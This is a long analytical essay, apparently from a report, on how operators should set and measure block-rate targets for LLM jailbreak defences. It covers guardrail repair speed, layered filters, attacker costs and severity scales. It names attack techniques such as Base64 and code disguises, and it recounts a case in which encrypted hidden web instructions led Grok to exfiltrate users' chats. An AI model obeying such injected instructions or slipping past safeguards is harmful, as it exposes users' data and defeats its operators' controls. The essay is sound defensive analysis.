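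MLCommons, an organisation that develops shared benchmarks for AI, has tested attacks that are more plainly old. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, which uses public, widely shared attacks. As in version 1.0, the edition by Maple and colleagues, each system gets the same harmful requests plain and disguised. The main result is the Resilience Gap:

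Resilience Gap = share of safe replies to plain prompts − share of safe replies under attack.

According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, 35 of 39 text models received a lower safety grade under attack, and the share of safe replies fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points. For five models that also accept images, the share fell by 25.27 points. Developers could have prepared for both the attacks, which were public, and the harmful prompts, which came from a set that MLCommons provides for practice.

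The models tested were all open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, and they had no operator's filters. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's tracker also found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. A well-defended application should therefore do better than the average in version 0.5. The smaller gap in version 1.0 isn't evidence of progress, because the two versions aren't comparable.

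The Resilience Gap can't replace a block rate, either. Suppose one system gives safe replies to 95 percent of plain prompts and 80 percent of disguised ones, a gap of 15 points, while another gives safe replies to 70 and 62 percent, a gap of 8 points. The second system has the smaller gap but fails almost twice as often on disguised prompts.

The objection does show that an operator shouldn't neglect known attacks. They take almost no effort to use, so even people with no skill can break an application that fails to block them. Once an application blocks nearly all of them, however, its score on known attacks can't rise much and reveals little about the remaining risk.

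### The exposure window

Another objection is that an operator should care less about whether the first attempt succeeds than about how long a successful technique keeps working. A simple model makes the comparison easier. Let *b* be the share of attempts with a new technique that the application blocks before anyone repairs it, *a* the number of attempts per day, and *d* the number of days from the first attempt to the repair. The expected number of successes before the repair is

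successes = (1 − b) × a × d.

At ten attempts a day, an application that blocks 80 percent and takes seven days to repair allows 0.2 × 10 × 7 = 14 successful attacks. One that blocks 60 percent but takes one day to repair allows 0.4 × 10 × 1 = 4. To match that, the first application would need a two-day repair time or a block rate of about 94 percent.

In this model, halving the share of attempts that get through has the same effect as halving the repair time. For example, blocking 90 percent of attempts instead of 80 helps as much as making repairs in three and a half days instead of seven. Which is cheaper depends on the operator.

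The result also depends on when the attempts arrive. The next table compares the same two applications under three patterns.

| Attempts with the new technique | 80% blocked, repair after 7 days | 60% blocked, repair after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten every day | 14 | 4 |
| Ten on the first day, then none | 2 | 4 |
| Ten on the first day, doubling every day | 254 | 4 |

Fast repair matters most for techniques that are easy to copy. If a single attacker makes ten attempts in an afternoon and leaves, a repair the next day comes too late, and the application with the higher block rate does better. If somebody posts the technique on a forum and the number of attempts doubles daily, a fast repair is far more valuable.

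The model treats the block rate and the repair time as separate, but each can affect the other. Blocked attempts with a new technique leave a record that the application's staff can study, whereas a technique that always succeeds may leave no alert. A high first-exposure block rate can therefore shorten the exposure window as well as reduce the number of successes within it. The window doesn't get shorter if the application blocks some techniques every time and others never, because its staff will then see only the techniques that don't need a repair.

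### How quickly defenders can repair a guardrail

The idea of relying on repair goes back at least to *Rapid Response*, a November 2024 paper that proposed blocking whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. In September 2025, Swanda and colleagues at Cisco similarly argued that defenders should shift their focus from building the best possible detector at one moment to adapting quickly, because attackers start looking for a way around each new detector as soon as it comes out.

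Cisco uses its text rules as a stopgap while it retrains its detectors. Analysts check each new rule against a large store of past prompts to see whether it would block legitimate ones, then release it gradually. Releasing a retrained model takes several days to weeks. For part of that time, the new model runs beside the old one on live traffic without blocking anything, so the team can compare the two models' decisions.

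Analysts can't deal with every threat at once, so Cisco gives each report a priority score from 0 to 5:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3.

*T* is the priority of the attack technique, *M* the priority of the affected models, *S* the credibility of the source and *E* the ease of carrying out the attack. This is a sensible way to find the threats that matter most, but it may delay the response to unfamiliar ones. A technique that isn't on Cisco's priority list gets the lowest value for *T*, and papers that haven't been peer reviewed get a lower value for *S*. A new technique in a preprint could therefore rank low unless an analyst moves it up.

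*AdaptiveGuard* reports that, before any update, LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72 percent of plain unsafe prompts. It blocked 50 percent when an attack called SmartGPT disguised them, 20 percent with Code Chameleon, which hides a request in computer code, and 12 percent with Base64, a standard way of encoding text.

The researchers then built their own guardrail from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It flags prompts that lie far from its training data and learns from them one at a time. They tested it on ten attacks, training it on about half of each attack's prompts and measuring the result on the rest. When they used a fresh copy for each attack, the guardrail typically reached its best block rate after two examples, although the hardest attack took 38. LlamaGuard typically needed four examples with the same kind of training.

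When the new guardrail learned all ten attacks in sequence, it blocked every test prompt. When the researchers stopped training on each attack once the guardrail blocked 95 percent, it blocked 98 percent of test prompts on average. It blocked only 86 percent of Base64 prompts and 92 percent of prompts translated into Zulu.

These results are impressive for such a small model, but live traffic would be harder. The training and test prompts for each attack used the same method of disguise, so the scores after the updates measure performance on known techniques. The experiment also used only attacks that the guardrail's detector had already flagged, whereas Ming and colleagues found that the detector missed two of Sangfor's six threats completely. An operator would also have to check that an unusual prompt is harmful before training the filter to block it.

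What happens after a repair matters too. If attackers keep using the technique and the repaired application blocks a share *r* of their attempts, the total over *T* days is

successes = a × [(1 − b) × d + (1 − r) × (T − d)].

The table applies this to ten attempts a day over a quarter of 90 days.

| Blocked before repair | Days to repair | Blocked after repair | Successes before | Successes after | Total |
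|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 | 99% | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| 60% | 1 | 98% | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| 60% | 1 | 86% | 4 | 125 | 129 |

In the last row, which uses *AdaptiveGuard*'s result for Base64, nearly all the successful attacks come after the repair. So most harm happens in the exposure window only if the repair works well or the attackers give up. Otherwise, performance on known techniques matters more than the first-exposure block rate or the speed of repair.

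Sangfor's system shows what a company can do in production. Ming and colleagues break down the time for one new threat as follows.

| Step | Approximate hours |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and collect examples | 2 |
| Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples | 5 |
| Software checks the samples and selects those that the guardrail finds difficult | 3 |
| Engineers' servers retrain the guardrail | 6 |
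| Total | 16 |

Two of the six threats the paper describes in detail needed another eight hours of training. When staff did most of this work by hand, each threat took 40 to 90 hours, and the team could handle only three or four a month. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, and staff took over the other one, the attack in a low-resource language.

The 16 to 24 hours start when staff begin to confirm the threat, not when it is first used. If a technique circulates for six days before anyone notices it, cutting the repair from 90 to 16 hours shortens the exposure window from about 9.8 to 6.7 days. At ten attempts a day and an 80 percent block rate, successful attacks fall from about 20 to 13. Cutting repair time by 82 percent therefore prevents only about a third of the successful attacks, so an operator in this position would gain more from noticing attacks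 sooner.

Repairs can also be limited to one domain. Timm and colleagues found ten expert-guided universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

Fast repairs can cause false positives as well. Swanda and colleagues point to security companies whose faulty updates broke their customers' systems. A guardrail can also learn to block the disguise instead of the harmful request inside it. Qi and colleagues guard against this by training on harmless prompts in the same disguises. Without those prompts, their guardrail let through 81.5 percent of ordinary questions on one benchmark, down from 98.8 percent. An operator should therefore measure the false-positive rate again after every repair, even an urgent one.

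### Flaws that stay open

A fast repair system doesn't help if the supplier doesn't act. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a flaw in xAI's assistant Grok that let hidden instructions on a web page steal a user's chats and personal information. Researchers told xAI about the flaw in June 2026, but Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports that the attack still worked on 20 August, at least 51 days later.

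This was an indirect prompt injection, not a jailbreak by the user, but the exposure window works the same way. At ten attempts a day, an application that blocked 80 percent of them would have let through about 100 in 51 days. The supplier knew about the attack for all of that time, so it was no longer a zero-day. Attacks that the defender already knows about can therefore also cause harm in the exposure window.

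xAI may have had technical reasons for the delay, since models still have trouble separating instructions from data. It may also have considered the flaw less serious than the researchers did. In December 2024, Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quoted a researcher who had reported several earlier flaws of this kind, only for xAI to close all of them as "Informational".

Slow reporting can also lengthen the exposure window. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. If they are right, suppliers could shorten the window by making flaws easier to report, even without speeding up their engineering.

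An operator that rents its model and guardrail should therefore find out how long its suppliers have taken to fix past flaws, instead of relying on the times a system like Sangfor's can achieve. It can also keep its own simple filter, so its staff can block a text that is causing trouble while they wait for the supplier.

### When each measure deserves more weight

The most important consideration is probably how much damage one success can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a scale that helps to separate the cases. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale rates a cyber jailbreak from zero to three on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The gain in abilities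 counts most. The forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects comments, but the distinctions are still useful.

If a single answer could help someone cause great and lasting harm, blocking new payloads deserves the most weight. Nobody can take the answer back, so a repair the next day protects only against later attackers. Ten independent attempts have an 89 percent chance of at least one success at an 80 percent block rate, and a chance of over 99 percent at a 60 percent block rate. Neither application in the exposure-window example would be adequate here, however fast its repairs. The operator also needs to know how well the application resists an attacker who adapts, because people who want such an answer may be willing to spend days trying to get it.

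Speed of repair deserves more weight when each success does little harm but many people can copy the technique. Most attacks on the bank's assistant are probably like this. It is a problem if one customer gets general advice about avoiding a money-laundering check, but a much bigger one if thousands can get it by pasting the same text. For such attacks, the bank should track how long its staff take to notice a new technique, how long the repair takes and how well the repaired assistant handles rewordings.

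Known payloads matter more when the application still fails against them, or when most attacks in the operator's logs reuse old material. Testing them takes little work, and the operator doesn't have to prove that they are new. They can later be used to check that fixes still work. But once two guardrails do well on public payload sets, as five of the eight that Ming and colleagues tested did, a buyer needs new payloads to tell which is better.

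## How a target such as 80 percent might be justified

The bank's assistant blocked 40 of 50 new payloads. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm successful attacks and wrongly blocked requests cause, and on who the attackers are.

No official standard or scholarly study appears to set 80 percent as a target for new payloads. The closest match is in Young's chart of the overall accuracy of ten guardrails, which has a dashed line at 50 percent for chance level and another at 80 percent for "strong performance". Three guardrails scored above 80 percent, ranging from 81.0 to 85.3 percent. The caption gives no reason for choosing 80 percent. Overall accuracy also counts harmless prompts that a guardrail correctly allows, and most of the prompts were public. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy but flagged only about a third of the harmful new prompts.

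FAR.AI uses a similar figure, 75 percent, to classify attacks rather than to set a target for defences. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on at least that share of the harmful requests in a domain. Timm and colleagues set the threshold high partly so that a few ambiguous requests could not decide the result. That is a good reason for a threshold in a test, but it has no bearing on how many successful attacks an operator can tolerate.

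An operator that wants to use 80 percent therefore needs its own argument for that target. It could base the argument on what existing defences achieve, the loss it can tolerate, the harm done by blocking legitimate requests, the effort and expense the defence imposes on attackers, or the other layers of defence around the one it is testing.

### What existing defences achieve

A target helps a buyer choose only if some products meet it and others don't. On present evidence, 80 percent is such a target. None of the five guardrails compared earlier flagged more than about 55 percent of Young's harmful new prompts. The guardrail that Qi and colleagues trained against 200 attack strategies stopped 74 percent of attacks from families withheld from its training. In Gray Swan's tracker, Google's Gemini 4 Neon stopped about 94 percent of single attempts to get help with chemical or biological misuse.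 These figures come from different attacks and different parts of an application, so they give only a rough idea of the range.

The best-known defence against unfamiliar attacks is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that the company described in early 2025 and deployed with its model Claude Opus 4 that May. In Anthropic's main test, people spent thousands of hours searching for a universal jailbreak. This kind of test shows how long a defence holds out but does not measure the share of new payloads it blocks. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) also caution in *STACK* that time-limited red-teaming may represent attackers of low or medium skill well but could severely overestimate a system's security.

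Anthropic published a successor that needs less computation, Constitutional Classifiers++, in 2026, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Timm and colleagues credit the strong results of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on such defences, and say current safeguards are much more robust than their predecessors. A target based on what was achievable in early 2025 would therefore already be too low for these two developers.

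If 80 percent is attainable, it is a realistic demand and an operator at 50 percent has better options, but that doesn't make it acceptable to let through the other 20 percent. If every product on the market blocked 80 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon, perhaps nobody should offer the product.

### How much loss an operator can tolerate

A better argument starts from the damage. Let *N* be the number of new payloads that reach the application in a year, *L* the average loss when one gets through, *T* the loss that the operator can tolerate in a year, and *b* the block rate. The application lets through N × (1 − b) payloads on average, so the expected loss stays within the limit if

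N × (1 − b) × L ≤ T.

Solving for the block rate gives

b ≥ 1 − T / (N × L).

If an operator expects 40 new payloads and loses $50,000 on each one that succeeds, it would lose $2,000,000 if it blocked none of them. To keep total losses to $400,000, it needs a block rate of 1 − 400,000 / 2,000,000, or 80 percent. These figures are invented, and small changes to them would change the required block rate considerably.

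| New payloads a year | Loss per success | Tolerable loss | Required block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $10,000 | $400,000 | 0% |
| 40 | $20,000 | $400,000 | 50% |
| 40 | $50,000 | $400,000 | 80% |
| 80 | $50,000 | $400,000 | 90% |
| 40 | $5 million | $400,000 | 99.8% |

Operators can thus use the formula to derive a target, and 80 percent is only one possible result. The formula limits only the average annual loss, so losses in a bad year can be higher. At a block rate of 80 percent, the operator expects eight of the 40 payloads to succeed, but if the payloads are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that nine or more will. To have a 95 percent chance of staying within $400,000, the operator needs a block rate of about 88 percent.

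The loss per success is the hardest figure to estimate, because it has to include every use of the payload until somebody repairs the application. If each use causes a $500 loss and a hundred people use the payload before the repair, the loss is $50,000.

Moulton, O’Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, show how an operator can go from test results to money. They built a question-answering application on a small DeepSeek model, gave it a store of synthetic names and social security numbers, and attacked it with an automated scanner. If *s* of *n* attacks succeeded, they estimated the chance of success as

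(s + 1) / (n + 2).

This rule, which goes back to Laplace, keeps the estimate above zero even when no attack succeeds. For the bank's ten successes in 50 it gives 11/52, or about 21 percent. Moulton and colleagues then ran 10,000 simulations for each kind of attack. Each simulation determined whether the attack succeeded and, if so, drew a loss from a range based on IBM's 2024 report on the cost of data breaches.

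Without protection, the total expected loss was $313,000. Three safeguards, each assumed to cost $30,000, were compared by how much they reduced expected loss per dollar.

| Safeguard | Reduction in expected loss per dollar |
|---|---|
| Access rules that keep personal data away from the model | 9.83 |
| Software that removes personal data from retrieved documents | 5.97 |
| NeMo Guardrails, a filter on the model's answers | 0.05 |

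The filter cost $30,000 and saved about $1,500, while the access rules saved about $295,000. The comparison favours the access rules, because the researchers modelled them by making the personal data completely unavailable, and a different configuration of the filter might have done better. The attacks mostly tried to extract data or plant instructions, so the figures don't apply to jailbreaks in general. Still, the result suggests that an operator who can reduce the loss per success, for example by limiting what the model can see or do, may not need a higher block rate. In the formula, cutting *L* from $50,000 to $20,000 lowers the required rate from 80 to 50 percent.

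### When another blocked attack costs more than it saves

The loss formula sets a minimum, and wrong blocks limit how far an operator should go beyond it. Suppose the bank's filter has an adjustable threshold, and staff have measured the effect of each setting over a quarter with 50 new payloads and 100,000 legitimate questions. The figures are invented, except those for the last step, which repeat the earlier example of widening the safety margin.

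| Change in block rate | Change in false-positive rate | Extra payloads stopped | Extra wrong blocks | Wrong blocks per extra payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | 0.3% to 0.5% | 5 | 200 | 40 |
| 70% to 80% | 0.5% to 1% | 5 | 500 | 100 |
| 80% to 90% | 1% to 4% | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |

The bank should keep lowering the threshold as long as stopping one more payload saves more than the resulting wrong blocks cost. If each wrong block leads to a $5 phone call, raising the block rate from 70 to 80 percent costs $500 per payload stopped, and raising it from 80 to 90 percent costs $3,000. A target of 80 percent is therefore best if a successful payload costs the bank between $500 and $3,000. If it costs less, the bank should accept a lower block rate, and if it costs more, the bank should aim for at least 90 percent.

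The comparison has to use the additional wrong blocks at each step, not the average. At the 80 percent setting, the bank makes 1,000 wrong blocks and stops 40 payloads, an average of 25 wrong blocks per payload. Stopping five more payloads would add 3,000 wrong blocks, while an estimate based on that average would be about 125.

This argument also shows why a block-rate target needs a limit on false positives. In their experiments, McKenzie and colleagues set every defence to refuse 15 percent of a sample of harmless requests, a rate they describe as impractically high for most applications. A vendor could meet an 80 percent target with such a setting, but the bank would then turn away 15,000 legitimate questions a quarter.

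The bank should repeat the calculation whenever it replaces the classifier, because a better one would change the figures in the table. If a new version could block 90 percent of payloads with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the old reason for stopping at 80 percent would no longer hold.

### What a block rate costs an attacker

An operator might accept that some attacks succeed if failure is expensive enough to put most attackers off. To see what 80 percent achieves, let *E* be the number of tries an attacker needs on average. The attacker always makes one try. With probability *b* the application blocks it, and if the tries are independent the attacker is then back at the start and needs another *E* tries on average. So

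E = 1 + b × E, which gives E = 1 / (1 − b).

At 80 percent, the attacker needs five tries on average. If a try costs *c* in time and fees, an attacker who hopes to gain *G* loses money on average when c / (1 − b) is more than *G*, which means that the block rate has to exceed

1 − c / G.

| Block rate | Average tries | Average cost at $2 a try |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | $10 |
| 95% | 20 | $40 |
| 99% | 100 | $200 |
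| 99.8% | 500 | $1,000 |

A block rate of 80 percent would thus deter a rational attacker who expects to gain less than $10, such as someone who wants a chatbot to write something rude for a screenshot. It would hardly slow down a fraudster. Attackers who learn from refusals would probably need fewer tries than this rate implies.

FAR.AI has published the most direct estimates of what it costs to break current models. Timm and colleagues calculate that a random search with their tools finds a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that $24 is enough if the attacker only wants help with cyberattacks from Grok 4.5. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where the search found nothing, the post estimates that an attacker using this method would probably have to spend more than $14,000.

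These amounts are not directly comparable with the costs in the table, which are for one answer. An attacker pays once to find a universal jailbreak and can then reuse it, so $58 spread over 100 requests is 58 cents each. FAR.AI also assumes an attacker who already has its software but puts in little effort. An attacker without it would have to build something similar, and an expert could probably find a jailbreak more cheaply.

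The $14,000 is a lower bound on the cost of one kind of search, and other methods may cost less or succeed where this one fails. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Still, a difference in cost of more than a hundredfold between models could deter an attacker with little money, though that attacker might then choose a weaker model.

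An operator can raise the attacker's costs without blocking more payloads. Suppose the application closes an account after three blocked tries. At a block rate of 80 percent, an attacker loses about one account on average before succeeding. If a replacement account costs $50, because it requires a new phone number and proof of identity, the attacker's average cost rises from $10 to about $60. Raising the cost that much through the filter alone would require a block rate of about 97 percent.

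### Several layers of 80 percent

An operator may consider 80 percent sufficient for one layer because other layers can block what it misses. If three layers each block 80 percent of payloads and their failures are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of payloads get through all three, so together the layers block 99.2 percent.

The layers are unlikely to fail independently, because a payload that gets past the input filter is often unusual in a way that also helps it get past the model and the output filter. In the following table, each of three layers still blocks 80 percent of payloads, but some payloads always get past all three, and the layers are independent only for the rest.

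| Share of payloads that no layer recognises | Block rate of each layer | Block rate of all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 99.2% |
| 5% | 80% | 94.6% |
| 10% | 80% | 89.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, the second and third layers add nothing. A buyer can't tell which row applies if the vendor reports only the rate of each layer. An attacker can also target the layers one at a time. McKenzie and colleagues did this to one layered defence and raised the attack success rate from 0 to 71 percent.

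Layers help most when they rely on different evidence. Timm and colleagues recommend combining text filters with monitors of the model's reasoning and internal signals. They argue that monitors of internal signals are often harder to get past than text filters, because they depend on how the model represents the text it is writing. An operator that uses several layers should still set its target for the whole application.

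### Why one percentage can mislead

For some kinds of harm, a single successful jailbreak is enough. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published the results of a covert test of four widely used chatbots. Its investigators asked for plans for violent attacks. All four chatbots refused at first, but the investigators used familiar jailbreak techniques to get a plan from each in less than 12 hours.

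The published account omits how many attempts the investigators needed, so nobody can calculate a block rate from it. Homeland Security Newswire also notes that the failure's importance depends on the other defences against such an attack. But the objection is very strong where the harm is grave and the attacker is patient. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's tracker likewise showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. In these domains, a first-exposure block rate of 80 percent, or even 95, is a poor guide to whether a determined person will eventually get an answer.

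A target also gives the operator a reason to choose easy tests, which can raise the result without making customers safer. If the bank had collected 60 variants instead of 30, and its assistant had blocked them at the same rate, the overall result would have been 85 percent rather than 80. Leaving out the five payloads with new techniques would instead have raised the result to 87 percent.

An operator can limit this temptation by fixing the proportions of variants, combinations and new techniques before the test, and by having someone outside the company choose the payloads. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers use shared benchmarks and publish results for each category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates. A first-exposure test would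 still need new payloads each time.

An average can also hide a family of attacks that always works. Suppose 50 payloads come from ten families of five. An assistant that blocks every payload in eight families and none in the other two has a block rate of 80 percent, but attackers who notice can switch to the two families it doesn't block. A second assistant that blocks four of the five payloads in every family has the same block rate, but no family always gets past it.

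An operator could therefore add a minimum block rate for each family, such as 50 percent. If the assistant blocks all five payloads from a family, the 95 percent interval starts at 57 percent, which is just enough to show that the family meets the minimum. If it blocks four, the interval starts well below 50 percent, and the tester needs more payloads from that family. FAR.AI avoids part of the problem by never pooling results across domains, so a jailbreak that works on explosives counts as universal even if the model refuses everything about biology.

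Given these objections, a single percentage is a poor guarantee of safety, but it is still useful because an operator needs some way to decide whether a new filter is acceptable. The objection about a single successful jailbreak matters most for severe harms, so operators might set different targets for different levels of severity.

### Targets that rise with severity

Two proposed scales rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic published an early draft of one in July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5. The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of the other in November and is taking comments until 21 December. Both cover only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware calls the two strikingly similar and notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the forum.

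| What the scale considers | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Gain for the attacker | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | From nothing new (0) to roughly what a model without safeguards can do (3) |
| Range | How many targets, tasks or attack types it works on | From one specific action (0) to at least two unrelated categories of attack (3) |
| Effort to use | How much work turns it into a running attack | From constant expert steering (0) to an automated attack by a novice (3) |
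| Effort to find | How easily an attacker can obtain it | From great expense or special access (0) to something anyone can look up (3) |
| Result | Five levels, from informational to critical | A rating from low to critical |

In Anthropic's draft, the scores on the four axes add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for example if a fix is unlikely soon, but they may not lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the scoring stops and the level is zero. In the forum's framework, the attacker's gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the final rating.

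Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, and an operator can use this to set targets. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, equally many payloads arrive at each level, and the operator accepts the same expected harm from each, then it can allow only a fifth as many failures at each level as at the one below.

| Severity | Share that may get through | Target |
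|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% |
| Medium | 4% | 96% |
| High | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Critical | 0.16% | 99.84% |

The factor of five and the starting point of 80 percent are assumptions, and neither proposal contains such targets. The table mainly shows how quickly the required block rate rises with severity. A rate that is just adequate for low-severity jailbreaks would let through 125 times as many critical ones as the critical target allows.

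The scales rate a jailbreak after somebody has found it, but an operator has to set its target before the payload arrives. The operator should therefore classify the kinds of help it wants to withhold according to the worst that a successful jailbreak could deliver. The effort needed to find a jailbreak is of little use here because it changes over time. In Anthropic's draft, a technique scores zero on that axis while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential and gets the maximum score once it is public.

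The attacker's gain from a jailbreak also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw then. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate zero today. A target based on severity therefore needs a review date.

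The bank can't adopt either scale as it stands. Anthropic lists fraud and general financial crime among the subjects its cyber classifiers don't cover. But the bank can ask similar questions about money laundering, such as whether an answer tells a criminal more than they could easily find elsewhere, and whether the same payload works for many schemes.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that is useful for deciding which flaw the industry should repair first. The score is a weighted sum of the share of vendors affected (25 percent), the share of models affected (15 percent), the share of subjects the technique works on (30 percent) and the fidelity of the output (30 percent). A technique that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has a fidelity of 80 percent scores 6.95. The score is less useful for setting a target,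 because the formula leaves out how much damage the answer could do in the real world.

### Other standards

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0, requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak from its list of techniques can reliably get a model to give usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. It does not set an average block rate. Timm and colleagues justify the requirement as attainable because at least some large developers already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. They present the standard as a minimum. A model that fails it is easy to break, but one that passes may still be insecure because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

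A model can meet an 80 percent target but fail the Minimal Standard, or miss the target but pass the standard. Suppose 80 of 100 payloads never work and the other 20 work on every request. The block rate is 80 percent, but the model has 20 universal jailbreaks and fails the standard. Now suppose each of the 100 payloads works on 70 percent of requests. The block rate is only 30 percent, but no payload reaches FAR.AI's threshold of 75 percent, so its test would find no universal jailbreaks.

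FAR.AI's threshold is also harder for an attacker to reach than it looks. When Timm and colleagues checked their automatic judges against people, the judges missed 23.6 percent of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3 percent of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly across attacks, a jailbreak would have to succeed on about 98 percent of requests to score 75 percent. The errors were not even, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have missed some jailbreaks. They say this doesn't affect the comparison between models, but a count of zero jailbreaks is still weaker evidence than it seems.

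A buyer can use the standard to rule out weak products before paying for a first-exposure test, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could require products bought by public bodies to meet it.

MLCommons reports that none of 39 models had a jailbreak score equal to its ordinary safety rating, so a standard that allowed no loss of safety under attack would currently fail all of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* offers five principles as a step-by-step plan for evaluation.

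GovAI's proposal comes closest to a target that depends on circumstances. It recommends that developers specify how their safeguards will become stricter as a model's ability to help with biological harm increases. It also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine several kinds of evidence to show whether a product is adequately protected against a given type of attacker. This is more complicated than a single percentage, but it fits the problem better because an amateur with a few hours and a well-funded group require different defences.

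### Targets for three applications

The next table applies the loss formula to a shop's assistant, the bank's assistant and a frontier model (one of the most capable models available). All the inputs are invented. The bank's assistant receives 50 payloads a quarter, or 200 a year, and a tenth of them are designed to extract something severe, such as a complete scheme for laundering large sums.

| Application | New payloads a year | Loss per success | Tolerable loss a year | Required block rate |
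|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 100 | $200 | $10,000 | 50% |
| Bank, ordinary requests | 180 | $2,000 | $70,000 | 81% |
| Bank, severe requests | 20 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 95% |
| Frontier model, mass harm | 1,000 | $1 million to $100 million | $10 million | 99% to 99.99% |

The shop's assistant answers questions about sizes and deliveries and can't issue refunds, so a jailbreak mostly results in an embarrassing screenshot. The loss formula requires only 50 percent, but the shop may want more if the extra protection adds few wrong blocks. If a wrong block costs it $4 in lost profit, it should accept up to 50 wrong blocks to stop one more payload. If its filter has the same trade-off as the bank's, going from 60 to 70 percent adds 40 wrong blocks for each extra payload stopped, and the shop should stop there. It would probably gain more from testing known payloads and repairing failures quickly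 than from raising the target beyond about 70 percent.

Two of the arguments support a target of roughly 80 percent for the bank's ordinary requests, provided that the bank's estimates are about right. The loss formula requires 81 percent. Also, a successful payload costs the bank $2,000 and a wrong block costs $5, so the bank should accept up to 400 wrong blocks for each additional payload stopped. That justifies going from 70 to 80 percent but not from 80 to 90. The bank's measured rate of 40 out of 50 doesn't prove that it meets the target, since the true rate could be as low as 67 percent even if all the payloads are independent. The bank should decide before testing whether the measured rate or the lower end of the confidence interval has to reach 80 percent.

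The severe requests need a separate target of 95 percent. In the earlier example, the assistant blocked only two of five, far short of that. The bank can use a much wider safety margin on these subjects, because stopping one severe payload is worth up to 10,000 wrong blocks at $5 each. It can also reduce the possible loss, for example by having staff review large transfers that the assistant prepares. To confirm the 95 percent, the bank would need to test about 60 independent severe payloads without a single failure. At 20 a year, collecting them would take three years, so the bank has to write or buy most of its test set.

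For the frontier model, the formula is useful mainly for showing how uncertain the required block rate is. Suppose the harm to be prevented would cost $10 billion. If one successful jailbreak in 10,000 led to it, the expected loss per success would be $1 million and the required block rate 99 percent. If one in 100 did, the expected loss would be $100 million and the required rate 99.99 percent. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. The higher rate would also be hard to demonstrate, because a developer would have to test about 30,000 independent new payloads with no failures.

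A developer in this position should treat the first-exposure block rate as one measurement among several. It could also require that the model pass the Minimal Standard, that skilled attackers who adapt find no universal jailbreak within a stated number of hours, and that monitoring detect such an attempt before it succeeds. These conditions should apply to each version of the product separately, as GovAI recommends, because a developer may sell the same model with strict filters to the public and looser ones to vetted researchers.
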